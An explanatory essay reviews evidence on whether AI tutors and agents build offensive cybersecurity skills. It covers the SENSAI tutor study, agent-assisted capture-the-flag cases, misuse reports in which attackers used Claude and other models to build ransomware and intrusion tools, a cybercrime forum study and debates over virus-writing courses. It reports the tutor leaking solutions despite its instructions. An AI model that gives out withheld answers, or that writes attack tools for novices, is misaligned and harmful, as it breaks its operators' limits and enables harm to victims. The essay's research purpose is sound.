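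The tutor could see a student's recent work, so she didn't have to describe where she was stuck. In *SENSAI*, Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili (2025) examined whether this helped, using data from an earlier year in which 2,742 people used the system. Learners who kept working between messages typically solved the challenge about 4 minutes after their last exchange, compared with about 7 minutes when the tutor had no work to look at. But learners who are trying things may be closer to the answer anyway. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that time to a solution doesn't necessarily measure teaching.

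Nelson and colleagues kept solutions out of the tutor, partly because they assumed that security students would try to trick it into revealing them. Tompkins and colleagues later found no systematic attempts to get around its instructions. The students may have been better behaved than expected, or seen little point in attacking a tutor without answers. They had also agreed to let researchers read their conversations, which may have discouraged attempts.

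The instructions described the learner as a "hacker" who had to manipulate programs to reach the flag. Some exercises, however, contained no weakness and only asked students to show that they understood something basic, such as how to write a short program. Nelson and colleagues found that the tutor could respond as if there were a weakness anyway, an unplanned effect that risked sending beginners to look for one. A tutor can therefore lead students to attempt attacks that an exercise doesn't call for, although here the likely result was confusion.

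### Requests for solutions

Two researchers sorted 4,000 queries by hand, and GPT-5.2 then used their categories to label the whole set. Its labels matched theirs well, with an agreement score of 0.82, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| What the student wanted | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| To check or fix her work | 34.7% |
| To pass on information, such as an error message | 21.8% |
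| Help with carrying out a step | 17.2% |
| Help with getting unstuck | 13.3% |
| To understand a concept or the challenge | 7.8% |
| The full solution | 3.5% |
| Something else | 1.7% |

The 3.5% figure understates how common requests for solutions were, because a student might ask a dozen ordinary questions before asking for the answer. Among conversations with at least four queries, about 19% included a request for the full solution.

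The tutor usually refused, but persistence sometimes worked. One student who kept asking eventually got enough help to solve the challenge. Tompkins and colleagues examined the tutor's final reply in 379 conversations and found that 55 of these replies (14.5%) contained a solution.

Only 5 of those 55 replies answered a request for the full solution. The other 50 mostly gave away more than the student had just asked for, such as a check of their code or a suggestion for what to do next. Some of these students may have asked for the solution earlier in the conversation, but most of the leaks don't seem to have come from students repeatedly pressing for it.

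The true rate could be higher or lower than 14.5%. The sample came from popular, straightforward challenges, where a leak is easiest to recognise and the model was probably most able to work out the answer. Students also tend to stop once they get a solution, so solutions are overrepresented in final replies. But a solution the tutor gave halfway through a conversation would not have counted.

All these leaks concerned assigned exercises, so they didn't take students beyond the syllabus. The learning trials suggest that explanations are more likely to do so, but only 7.8% of queries asked for help with understanding. Tompkins and colleagues also report that the tutor often explained concepts only when a student explicitly asked.

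### Short, reactive and proactive conversations

Slightly more than half of the conversations had three queries or fewer, and Tompkins and colleagues call these "short". They divided the rest with a statistical model that infers the goal behind each query, such as finding a bug, and groups conversations by how one goal leads to the next. In "reactive" conversations, students tended to start confused, paste in their work and wait for the tutor to find the problem. In "proactive" ones, they asked specific questions and moved between building a solution, checking it and trying to understand it.

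| Style | Share of conversations | Challenges completed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Proactive | 22.5% | 90.7% |
| Reactive | 23.8% | 87.5% |

Short conversations probably did best because students with one small question were nearly finished. The gap between proactive and reactive conversations grew from less than 1 percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last, which may mean that good questions matter more as the work gets harder.

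The evidence for that is weaker than the 14.3-point gap suggests. The last module's 475 longer conversations came from at most 181 students, some of whom were better at the work than others. If each conversation had come from a different student, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. Once the researchers allowed for differences between students and for making several comparisons, neither that module nor any other showed a statistically significant gap. Averaged across all nine modules, though, the odds of completion were 1.27 times as high in proactive conversations (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.51).

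Tompkins and colleagues also compared students with themselves. A student's completion rate was about 1.3 percentage points higher in proactive conversations than in reactive ones. This comparison removes differences in general ability, but students may have been more proactive on challenges they already partly understood. Students chose how to use the tutor, so the study can't show that teaching them to ask proactive questions would help.

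Completion rates do not measure what students learned, since a student who pasted in a leaked solution counts the same as one who worked for three hours.

### Harder material

Completion fell from 99% in the first module to 80.4% in the last. Of the 293 students whose survey answers the researchers analysed, 168 had stopped using the tutor or cut back. The most common reason, given by 77 of them, was that it was bad at harder challenges. Students complained that it repeated itself or gave generic advice, especially when failed attempts produced uninformative error messages. In the reverse-engineering module, where error messages identified the problem, reactive conversations were about as successful as short ones.

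Most students who had also used human teaching assistants rated the tutor worse than the assistants at explaining concepts, finding bugs and clearing up confusion. Only 41% of those surveyed agreed they could trust what it told them. Students who had more proactive conversations trusted it less, perhaps because they knew enough to notice its mistakes.

Eleven students stopped using the tutor or used it less because they had outgrown it. One no longer needed as much help with syntax, and another had memorised the commands. This is the study's most direct sign that students retained skills, but it is self-reported, and the course was meant to teach these skills. The students may also have learned them from lectures or practice. Ten others worried that relying on the tutor was hindering their learning.

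Grades show no sign of a large effect either. Students who had at least two conversations with the tutor in a module scored 0.2 percentage points higher than those who had one or none (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +2.1). This comparison could hide a real benefit if the students who struggled most were the ones who asked for help.

Students' use of other AI tools complicates all these results. University rules forbade these tools, but one student admitted switching to ChatGPT with OpenAI's o3 model because SENSAI's reasoning seemed too limited. The researchers could not tell how many others did the same, so some students who appear to have managed without AI may have used a better AI tool than SENSAI.

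The tutor did worse on harder material partly because it ran on GPT-4o. This unintentionally limited what the tutor could teach, since it could not explain attacks that were too advanced for the model. Agents built on newer models have since solved whole sets of challenges that people using chatbots could not solve. A tutor built on such a model could probably work out many of the solutions that SENSAI's designers kept off the system. It might explain the hard modules much better, leak more of the answers, or both.

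### One novice and an agent

Students also learn with agents, which can run security tools for them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria for almost a year. She had about six years of experience running computer systems but had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework in which a language model plans an attack and operates the tools.

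After practising on beginner exercises, she attempted five challenges from a national competition. Schachner and Wachter compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried challenges from the same competition and answered a survey about it.

| Challenge | Her hours | Others' average hours | Her attempts | Others' average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program flaw, beginner | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
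| Web, easy | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Miscellaneous, easy | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Cryptography, medium | 10 (unsolved) | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Reverse engineering, hard | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

She solved four of the five challenges, which is impressive for a newcomer. On every challenge she made more attempts than the others on average, and she spent less time on each. Schachner and Wachter suggest that an agent may help people learn strategy by letting them explore many approaches quickly. But many quick attempts could also mean that she or the agent was guessing.

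She wrote in a reflection that she could now do beginner tasks on her own but might still need help with advanced ones. She had once thought hacking was for an elite and now saw it as learnable. This resembles the early boost that RAND's novices got from chatbots, which may have come partly from motivation. However, the researchers did not test her without the agent, and a year of practice would have taught her something even without it.

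The study's biggest weakness is that its only subject was also one of its authors. The other author supervised the thesis on which the study was based, analysed the subject's reflections and already knew the framework's developers. The comparison group was also small, with as few as four people reporting on some challenges, and its members gave their times from memory. The case shows that an experienced IT worker can get started in this field with an agent's help, but not how often that happens or how much the agent contributed.

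### Competitions that allow AI

Some student competitions now allow AI and require teams to submit their chat logs. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* analyses three years of one such competition for teams in North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. In the main 2025 event, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. They could direct a model themselves, let an agent work alone or combine the two.

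| How the team worked | Teams | Average challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| People directed the model | 17 | 2.7 |
| Agent worked alone | 2 | 5.5 |
| Combination | 3 | 7.7 |

The paper warns against attributing this to the agents, since teams able to build one probably knew more to begin with. The bottom two rows also include only five teams, so one strong team could change an average a lot.

GPT-5.2 classified 48 conversations from the chat logs of teams that directed an AI model themselves, and labelled 29 of them (60.4%) "AI-dependent", meaning that the model led the problem-solving. Those conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. The person and the model reasoned together as equals in only seven conversations, which averaged about ten rounds. Two people checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12.

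SENSAI's students seem to have handed over much less of their work, although the two studies counted different things. The setting may explain some of the difference, since students gain less from asking for answers when a tutor refuses to give them, while a competition rewards whoever gets the flag.

People also delegate more to AI than they expect to. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* followed 41 participants in a 24-hour event on a university campus. Beforehand, most said they preferred to understand a command before running it. During the event, they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the AI suggested and typically reported the result back within 23 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges thought participants were often just passing messages between the AI and the computer.

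*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that AI agents give players a different kind of help than older software did. A player with an automated solver still had to find the weakness and decide how to use it. An agent can do that reasoning too, and the player may be left with an "illusion of competence". If so, a student could score well in a competition and overestimate what she can do alone.

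One participant in the campus event, who had no background in any of the subjects, kept asking the AI for information and used the answers in later tasks. The participant solved several challenges, finished second among the 12 or so people with no expertise, and later said that most of the difficulty was not knowing what to ask. The logs can't show whether the participant retained the knowledge. An AI agent working alone on the same challenges scored high enough for second place overall and cost less than $100 to run.

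The competition in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* also had a track for beginners, in which 29 people spent five weeks building agents to solve five exercises. Here the organisers meant to teach people how to automate an attack. A student may be able to use her agent on a different system without learning much about that system, so she may be able to do much more than solve the five exercises. The paper did not test whether the agents worked on other systems.

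### Skills outside the syllabus

None of these studies measured whether students gained skills outside the syllabus or tracked how they later used their skills. Tompkins and colleagues call for longer studies of whether skills last. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* leaves tests before and after the competition to future work.

Evaluations of other security tutors have different aims. *CyberMentor* (Wang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) used automated grading to judge whether its assistant's answers were helpful, correct and complete, which gives little evidence of what a student can do after reading them. *CyberBOT* (2025) describes a stronger design, with 39 students randomly assigned to use a course chatbot and 38 to work without AI. But its measures of learning are the course's own quizzes, projects and tests, so a student could learn a great deal beyond the syllabus without it affecting her marks.

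SENSAI's platform would suit a direct test of whether an AI tutor teaches more than the syllabus requires, because it also hosts topics more advanced than those in the introductory course. Researchers could give half the class the tutor for odd-numbered modules and the other half for even-numbered ones, so that nobody went without it all semester. After each module, everyone would attempt an unassigned challenge one step beyond it, without AI and under supervision, since some students would otherwise use another chatbot. If students did better after modules with the tutor, it would have taught them something beyond the syllabus.

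Later conduct would be much harder to study. Suppose that one student in a thousand went on to break into a system illegally. In a class of 720, the chance that nobody did so would be

0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 49%.

Even if researchers could follow every student for years and detect every crime, they would find no crimes in a class this size about half the time. If the tutor doubled the risk, they would still find none about 24% of the time.

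## Misuse reports and expert estimates

A single class is too small to show who later turns to crime, so evidence about real attacks has to come from people whom companies or the police have noticed. These people used general chatbots and coding agents, not tutors. Some had little skill but still did serious damage. It is harder to tell whether they learned anything from the AI or only had it do the work.

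### An attacker who could not adapt

In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker or very small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker used commercial AI models to plan the attacks and write most of the tools. The victims had basic security gaps, such as weak passwords.

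The attacker struggled whenever a system differed from the AI's plan. According to AWS, he could not work out why an attempt had failed or find another approach, and he usually moved on to an easier target. His notes recorded repeated failures. Five weeks of attacks apparently didn't teach him to manage without the plan, though AWS assessed his skill only once, for the whole campaign, so it could have missed some improvement.

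AWS could study the attacker this closely because he had left his plans and stolen data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker using the same AI would have left less to find, so cases like this one probably overrepresent people who don't know what they are doing.

### Depending on AI for months

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a ransomware seller with only basic coding skills. Anthropic traces the business to Britain and to at least January 2025, with packages priced from $400 to $1,200. The software became more advanced as the seller kept asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to improve it, but the seller still seemed unable to build or repair the complicated parts alone.

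Better products are therefore poor evidence of better skills, even in the case that comes closest to learning. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a novice who used Claude to improve his skills and to make malicious tools he could not otherwise have made. Anthropic's analysts thought his skills had improved. The tools show that he could do more with Claude's help, but someone would have had to watch him make a tool without Claude to know whether his own skills had improved.

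North Korean workers who took programming jobs abroad under false identities had longer to learn from AI. They used to need years of specialised training. Anthropic found that the ones using Claude held jobs at large companies but seemed unable to write code, find errors or compose a professional message without it. Anthropic calls their competence "simulated rather than possessed". If that is right, using AI every day kept them employed but did not teach them to program.

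But Anthropic is inferring this from what the workers asked. People stop asking about a task once they learn to do it, so the record consists mostly of questions about things they still can't do. Competent programmers also hand simple tasks to AI to save time. A long list of basic questions could come from someone who has learned nothing or from someone who has learned a fair amount and delegates the rest.

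### Teenagers arrested in Japan

Police accounts sometimes include a suspect's history, which companies rarely know. In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, the attack cancelled 46,812 accounts and forced the company to suspend the service briefly. That article and The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* both report that the boy used ChatGPT to create the program used in the attack.

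Police say the boy had been learning to program since about fourth grade and found the flaw in the service himself, so he already had the skill that beginners usually lack. ChatGPT may have only saved him time, or it may have helped him with a step he could not manage alone. The police account doesn't make clear which.

An earlier suspect, a 17-year-old from Osaka, admitted attacking the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he obtained about 7.25 million sets of member information with a program he made using ChatGPT. He told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. Police later arrested a second young man, who had also been in high school at the time of the attack. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that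 he denies some of the allegations.

The Japan Times (2025) reports that, in a case involving the phone company Rakuten Mobile, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16, who they believe fraudulently obtained at least 2,500 phone subscriptions and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency. The boys had written a program with the help of AI. But the scheme also depended on a huge collection of other people's login details, which The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports they had bought from an online acquaintance.

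### What banned accounts can show

Individual cases don't show how common misuse is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that users are shifting towards riskier activity without needing to become more skilled.

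Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). That would make sense if the AI was doing most of the work. Most of the users (80%) had misused Claude Code, which is an agent.

But the skill ratings came from Claude, which judged users by their requests and the tools they used. An expert and a beginner may send an agent nearly the same short request. If the ratings were often wrong, they would correlate weakly with risk even if skill mattered a lot. Guru and colleagues also compared accounts from the two halves of the year, which can't show whether any individual learned. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

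Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It gives the example of a French-speaking activist who, working alone in spring 2026, targeted 42 European organisations, including political parties and media outlets. The activist gained access to at least 14 of them and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement.

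That is a remarkable amount for one person to do, but Anthropic describes the results in much more detail than the activist's earlier abilities, and directing so much software work may have taken real experience. In another case, two of the attackers were undergraduates at a Chinese university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Their group targeted about fifty organisations, using AI agents that kept searching for weaknesses while the students were away. These students had training before they turned to Claude, so their case is weak evidence of what it can do for a beginner.

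Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also sees only its own users. Someone it bans can move to another company's model or download one, and whatever they learn there won't appear in Anthropic's records.

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers mainly use language models to speed up their work and rarely to carry out new kinds of attack. This is only partly reassuring, since the attacker in the AWS case got into hundreds of devices with familiar methods.

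### How offenders learn from each other

In the first half of the twentieth century, the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland proposed that people learn crime from those around them, including both the techniques and the attitudes that justify using them. A chatbot can explain a technique, but whether it can replace the friends who make an attack seem normal or admirable is less clear.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how computer crime came to require less technical skill. In the 1990s, newcomers to hacking communities typically started with tools that others had made and that they barely understood, and some became skilled over time. The tools were hard to use, so sellers ended up helping their customers, and eventually they could earn more by selling the whole attack as a service. By the time ChatGPT appeared, someone with almost no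 technical skill could already buy much of what they needed.

AI's contribution should be measured against what the person could have done without it. If a beginner could have rented an attack or copied a ready-made script, the AI may have added much less than one would assume from the fact that he couldn't write the program himself.

Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 discussions related to AI from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, to find out whether AI had changed how offenders learn. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 others. They found no significant evidence that beginners were successfully using chatbots sold for crime to learn or to make working tools. People claiming to be the developers of one much-publicised product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot.

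Experienced forum members found ordinary AI models useful, mostly for routine programming. They told beginners that they would need to understand code before they could ask for the right thing or notice a mistake. One warned that relying on AI had quickly weakened his skills, a worry that some of SENSAI's students shared. Beginners mostly preferred scripts that already worked, and many valued talking to other hackers and belonging to a community as much as the knowledge.

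Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026. By then, forum members had widely adopted Claude for general programming, but newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. AI had made more difference to spam, fake accounts and romance fraud than to breaking into computers. Hughes and colleagues' main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic".

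The study by Hughes and colleagues is the best evidence against the idea that AI is turning large numbers of beginners into capable attackers. The researchers looked at what ordinary forum members were doing, whereas companies publish their most striking cases. The researchers also point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. But they attribute part of their result to the safeguards on mainstream models, so beginners might do better with a capable model that had none.

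Their method could also miss the people who learn the most from AI. The forums were open to anyone, so the study leaves out private groups and more professional criminals. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving people valuable new abilities, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on them. That argument is good for anything people can sell but weaker for private learning, because a beginner who gets good answers from a chatbot has less reason to ask on a forum and may never appear in the data.

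The forum study and Anthropic's reports don't necessarily contradict each other. AI could help a few determined people a lot while most beginners make no progress with it.

### Expert estimates of the harm

Neither kind of evidence gives an overall figure for the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate one for nine types of attack, including a form of ransomware attack. Each of their models multiplies four factors:

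expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They first used past cases and threat data to estimate each factor when attackers use little or no AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do security tasks of a given difficulty. The following numbers are invented to show how such a model works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
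|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $27.7 million |

The expected harm nearly triples even though no factor rises by more than half. The higher chance of success can itself come from small gains at several steps, as in an attack chain.

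Errors in the figures multiply too. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each of the four figures with AI lies between half and twice the value in the table. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, but the 90% range for yearly harm still runs from about $7 million to $111 million, or from a quarter of $27.7 million to four times $27.7 million. The expert could not rule out that AI had reduced the harm. If all four errors went the same way, the range would be even wider. Murray and colleagues handle this with a computer simulation that repeatedly draws a plausible value for each factor and records how widely the totals spread.

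For one of the nine models, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, which can only range from 0% to 100%. They also disagreed more when the AI was assumed to be able to do harder tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable systems.

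Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, which let them produce estimates for all nine models. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the real ones and were less uncertain. Similar language models are likely to make the same mistakes, so the narrower range of their estimates does not necessarily mean they were more accurate.

The AI available at the time raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine models. All four factors contributed. AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than advanced ones, which does not support the common view that beginners gain the most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

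Such estimates also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues tied theirs to scores on two sets of security tasks so that others could update them as AI improved, but once AI can do every task in a set, its score can't rise any further. Experts have also both overestimated and underestimated AI. They expected it to help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial more than it did, and AI defeated AISI's hardest test network much sooner than AISI expected.

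In such a model, a tutor could affect attackers' chance of success and, if it gave more people the ability to attack, the number of attackers. But the model's factors do not distinguish between skill that attackers retain and work that they hand over to AI.

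## The debate over teaching people to attack computers

Long before AI tutors existed, teachers and security companies argued over whether courses in attacking computers produce better defenders or more attackers. The best-known dispute began in May 2003, when the University of Calgary in Canada announced a course in which students would write computer viruses, a type of malicious software (malware) that spreads by copying itself.

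### The virus course at Calgary

Fisher's *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* (2003) reports that the university billed the course as the first of its kind in Canada. John Aycock, a computer scientist, would teach it to fourth-year students that autumn. Within days, two linked networks of antivirus professionals, AVIEN and AVIEWS, condemned the plan. Their statement, published in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*, called creating new viruses "completely unnecessary". The networks feared that a student's virus would escape and that students would think the university approved of virus writing. They wanted the course to cover taking apart well-known viruses, watching live ones on an isolated network, and prevention.

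*College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (Gaudin, 2003) reports that the antivirus companies Sophos and Trend Micro said they would not hire anyone who had taken the course. Graham Cluley of Sophos told Times Higher Education that everybody in his field thought it "an appalling idea". *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (Ford and Allen, 2008) reports that more than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against virus writing as a teaching method.

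InformationWeek's *University Defends Virus-Writing Class* reported that the university went ahead anyway. In 2005 Aycock added a course on spam and spyware (software that secretly collects information about a computer's user). EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* describes a warmer response to this course. The head of one filtering company said he would rather hire engineers who already knew how spam worked.

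*Controversial course teaches spyware writing* (Gaudiano, 2006) reports that by late 2006 Aycock knew of no student who had misused what he taught. Ford and Allen, who opposed having students write malware, also saw no immediate damage from his classes or his students. Their view is stronger evidence than his because they had no reason to defend the course. But none of them describes trying to track what the graduates did afterward.

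### Ledin's course at Sonoma State

George Ledin of Sonoma State University in California argued in a 2005 essay in Communications of the ACM, *Not Teaching Viruses and Worms Is Harmful*, that computer science students should study viruses in circulation and write their own. He first taught such a course in spring 2007.

That June, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the course "just plain smart". In *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, Schneier (2007) reported that nobody had written a virus for a class project, no new malware had escaped and no dangerous criminal had graduated. But the semester had only just ended, so the students had had little time to use their new skills for good or bad.

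Reporters who visited the course saw students demonstrate malware they had made. Bohemian's *Virtual Virtues* (2008) describes six students running their programs on isolated computers. Kushner's *This Bug Man Is a Pest* (2008) describes a student running a program that secretly recorded everything typed on his machine. These accounts don't necessarily contradict Schneier's, since he wrote only about the first class and not all malware is a virus. Still, his post could give readers the impression that the students made nothing harmful.

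Antivirus companies again said they would not hire the students, and critics compared Ledin to A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to North Korea. The companies had a commercial stake in the argument, because Ledin had his students get past their products and told reporters the products were nearly useless. Universities also had something to gain, since Ford and Allen point out that virus-writing courses attract publicity, while their own course, in which nobody wrote malware, received almost none.

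The idea was older than either course. One reader of Schneier's blog recalled that the University of Florida assigned virus writing around 1995 and automatically failed anyone whose virus turned up outside the class. Ledin's course also lasted, and his Sonoma State University staff page, *Professor George Ledin*, lists it for spring 2018.

### Whether defenders need to write malware

Calgary argued that people who know enough about viruses to stop them also know enough to write them. Keith Rhodes, who tested the security of American government agencies, told Gaudin that some people hire a professional burglar to inspect their house because he notices things the owner would miss. Rhodes thought the course could work if it also taught right and wrong. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) later expressed the same view, stating that research on attacks shows which defences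 work in practice.

The antivirus professionals agreed that defenders must understand attacks, but denied that this requires writing viruses. Their second statement, Help Net Security's *Virus Writing Serves No Educational Purpose*, pointed out that students could examine more than 70,000 existing viruses. Their members had protected computers for years without writing one.

Ford and Allen taught a malware course along these lines at the Florida Institute of Technology. Students signed a promise not to write malware, built harmless programs that each illustrated one technique, and used simulations to study how malware spreads. Ford and Allen report good exam results and no incidents. They had no comparison group, but their course is at least evidence that students can learn a good deal about malware without making new threats.

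However, students may be able to write a virus even if their course leaves out the exercise. Randy Abrams of the security company ESET, a critic of Ledin, said in *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class* that any student past the first few courses should be able to write one. Ford and Allen similarly say that any strong programmer who works close to the machine should have the skills that malware writers use. If they are right, Ford and Allen's own graduates could write a virus too. Their rule reduced the risk of an accident during the course and avoided any appearance of approval, but it probably did much less to limit what students could do afterwards.

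Designers of AI tutors face the same difficulty. A tutor that explains how existing malware works but refuses to help write any may still bring a student within one step of writing their own.

### Knowledge that is already public

Aycock argues in *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry* (2006) that a would-be spammer doesn't need to spend four years at university when a web search can find the software in four minutes. A defender of the virus course told eWeek in 2003 that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed. Dan Seneker, a University of Calgary spokesman, doubted that anyone would spend $40,000 on a degree and wait years for one course in order to turn to crime.

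But Aycock also writes that detailed, organised information about the whole field is much harder to find. He assembled his course from almost 200 sources. If that work helps a future defender, it should also help a student with bad intentions. Someone can send spam today with ready-made software, but a course would better prepare them for when that software stops working. The attacker whom AWS studied had plenty of AI-written tools but didn't know what to do when they failed.

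The argument is therefore weakest for a good tutor, human or AI, because much of a tutor's value comes from selecting public information and explaining it at the learner's level. But general chatbots also do this, so a tutor with strict limits may offer a determined student little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

### Practice and reading

"Reading a book is not enough," Ledin wrote in his 2005 essay, which compared programming malware to a surgeon's clinical experience. In a second essay for Communications of the ACM in 2011, he went further and claimed that people come to understand things only by doing them. One Calgary graduate, who worked at a Canadian defence research agency, told Gaudiano that having written malicious software helped him judge whether the defences he proposed would work.

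Studies in other subjects support active practice, and so do the learning trials with AI, in which people who took ready-made answers tended to learn less. But this evidence supports practice in general, including the kind Ford and Allen's students did with harmless programs. In 2008 Ford and Allen knew of no study that had measured how well any method teaches people about malware. They conceded that students may pay more attention when they feel they are being given restricted knowledge.

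An experiment could help settle whether writing malware makes students better at defending against attacks. Half of a class would write malware in an isolated laboratory while the other half spent the same time taking existing malware apart. Both halves would then defend a practice system against an unfamiliar attack. If they did equally well, the case for writing malware would mostly disappear.

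Time spent on viruses also displaces other topics. Joe Telafici of the antivirus company McAfee said in *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class* that he would rather students learned why people fall for deception and how to prevent it. In *Let's Teach Malware When It's Ready*, a 2011 reply to Ledin, Guzdial accepts an optional course but opposes a compulsory one, because many computer science graduates go into other careers. His proposal would also mean fewer people learning to write malware, though his objection is not about safety.

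Universities have largely decided in favour of teaching attacks. According to *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement*, many companies still objected in 2005, but having students break into practice systems is now routine and employers want people with these skills. Happe and colleagues add a newer reason for such courses. They cite an estimated worldwide shortage of 4.7 million security workers and worry that AI will take over the junior tasks on which newcomers used to learn. None of this shows that the early critics were wrong about the risk of harm, because employers can find most graduates useful even if a few become criminals.

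### Where the students end up

Radziwill, Romano and colleagues (2015), in *The Ethics of Hacking*, recommend teaching hacking but also present arguments against it, including that young people may get the tools before they have learned to reason about ethics. Early courses could not rely on other classes to teach ethics. *Course Material Selection Rubric for Creating Network Security Courses* (2009) cites a 2005 finding that most universities did not require computing students to take an ethics course. *Pedagogic Challenges in Teaching Cyber Security* (2022) still describes students working out their own ethics because degrees cover the subject too late or in too little depth.

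The philosopher John Sullins was the ethics adviser for Ledin's course. His paper *A Case Study in Malware Research Ethics Education* (2014) describes starting with a professional code of conduct and then moving on to personal character, because malware researchers often face situations that no such code covers. Sullins also warns that someone who trains herself to think like a criminal might lose some of her ability to make good choices, like an undercover officer who goes bad. He assessed students through discussions and exams, which show how well they can reason about a case but not how they will behave years later.

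Andy Farnell, who teaches security at several European universities, wrote in Times Higher Education that some of his students attend the classes on attack but never turn up for the ones on defence. He is sure that some will become criminals or work for hostile states, but he doesn't know which ones. The students may not know either until they graduate, fail to find a legitimate job and discover that somebody else wants their skills. Farnell still thinks the benefits of teaching outweigh the risks, as long as teachers also pass on values such as tolerance and respect for privacy.

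Ledin answered in his 2011 essay that doctors and pharmacists also learn how to kill. Every profession has a few bad members, and society is still better off training the rest. This is a good argument against banning the courses, but the comparison with medicine is imperfect. A doctor needs a licence to practise and can lose it, while an attacker needs no permission and may be able to harm thousands of people at once.

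Trained students sometimes become attackers, like the two undergraduates in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Their case shows that education doesn't guarantee good conduct, but it can't show whether their courses made an attack more likely.

### What 110 students wrote

In *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education* (2023), Hynninen reviewed claims that hacking courses turn students into criminals and found them mostly anecdotal. The most vocal warnings rested on the opinions of security professionals and lecturers. He then analysed 110 student reflections from four successive years of his own introductory course in Finland. Most of the exercises in the course involved attacks, and at the end students could hand in a short reflection on three things they had learned and how they would use them.

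By Hynninen's count, 106 of the 110 students described their skills in an ethically sound way, and the other four wrote only about learning to use hacking tools. Students chose defensive and general topics more often than hands-on hacking. He concludes that the "horror scenarios" in earlier work were mostly a non-issue for his students.

The figure of 106 is only partly reassuring. Just 76 of the reflections contained any ethical statement, even an implied one, so at least 30 of the "ethically sound" students had not mentioned ethics at all. Saying that the skills would be useful in a security career was enough to count as an implied statement. Hynninen, who was also the students' teacher, sorted the reflections alone.

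In the last year, Hynninen added questions about legal and illegal uses to the weekly exercises. The share of reflections with an ethical statement rose from 68% the year before to 88%. The questions may have made students think harder, or students may have learned what their teacher hoped to read. Hynninen replies that even a student who writes to please the teacher is making an ethical consideration. That is true, but a student can know the expected answer without acting on it, and one who planned a crime would have good reason to give it.

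The students also wrote before they had had much chance to misuse anything. Suppose that Hynninen had instead followed all 110 for years and found no crimes. If the true rate were 2.7%, he would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none:

0.973¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

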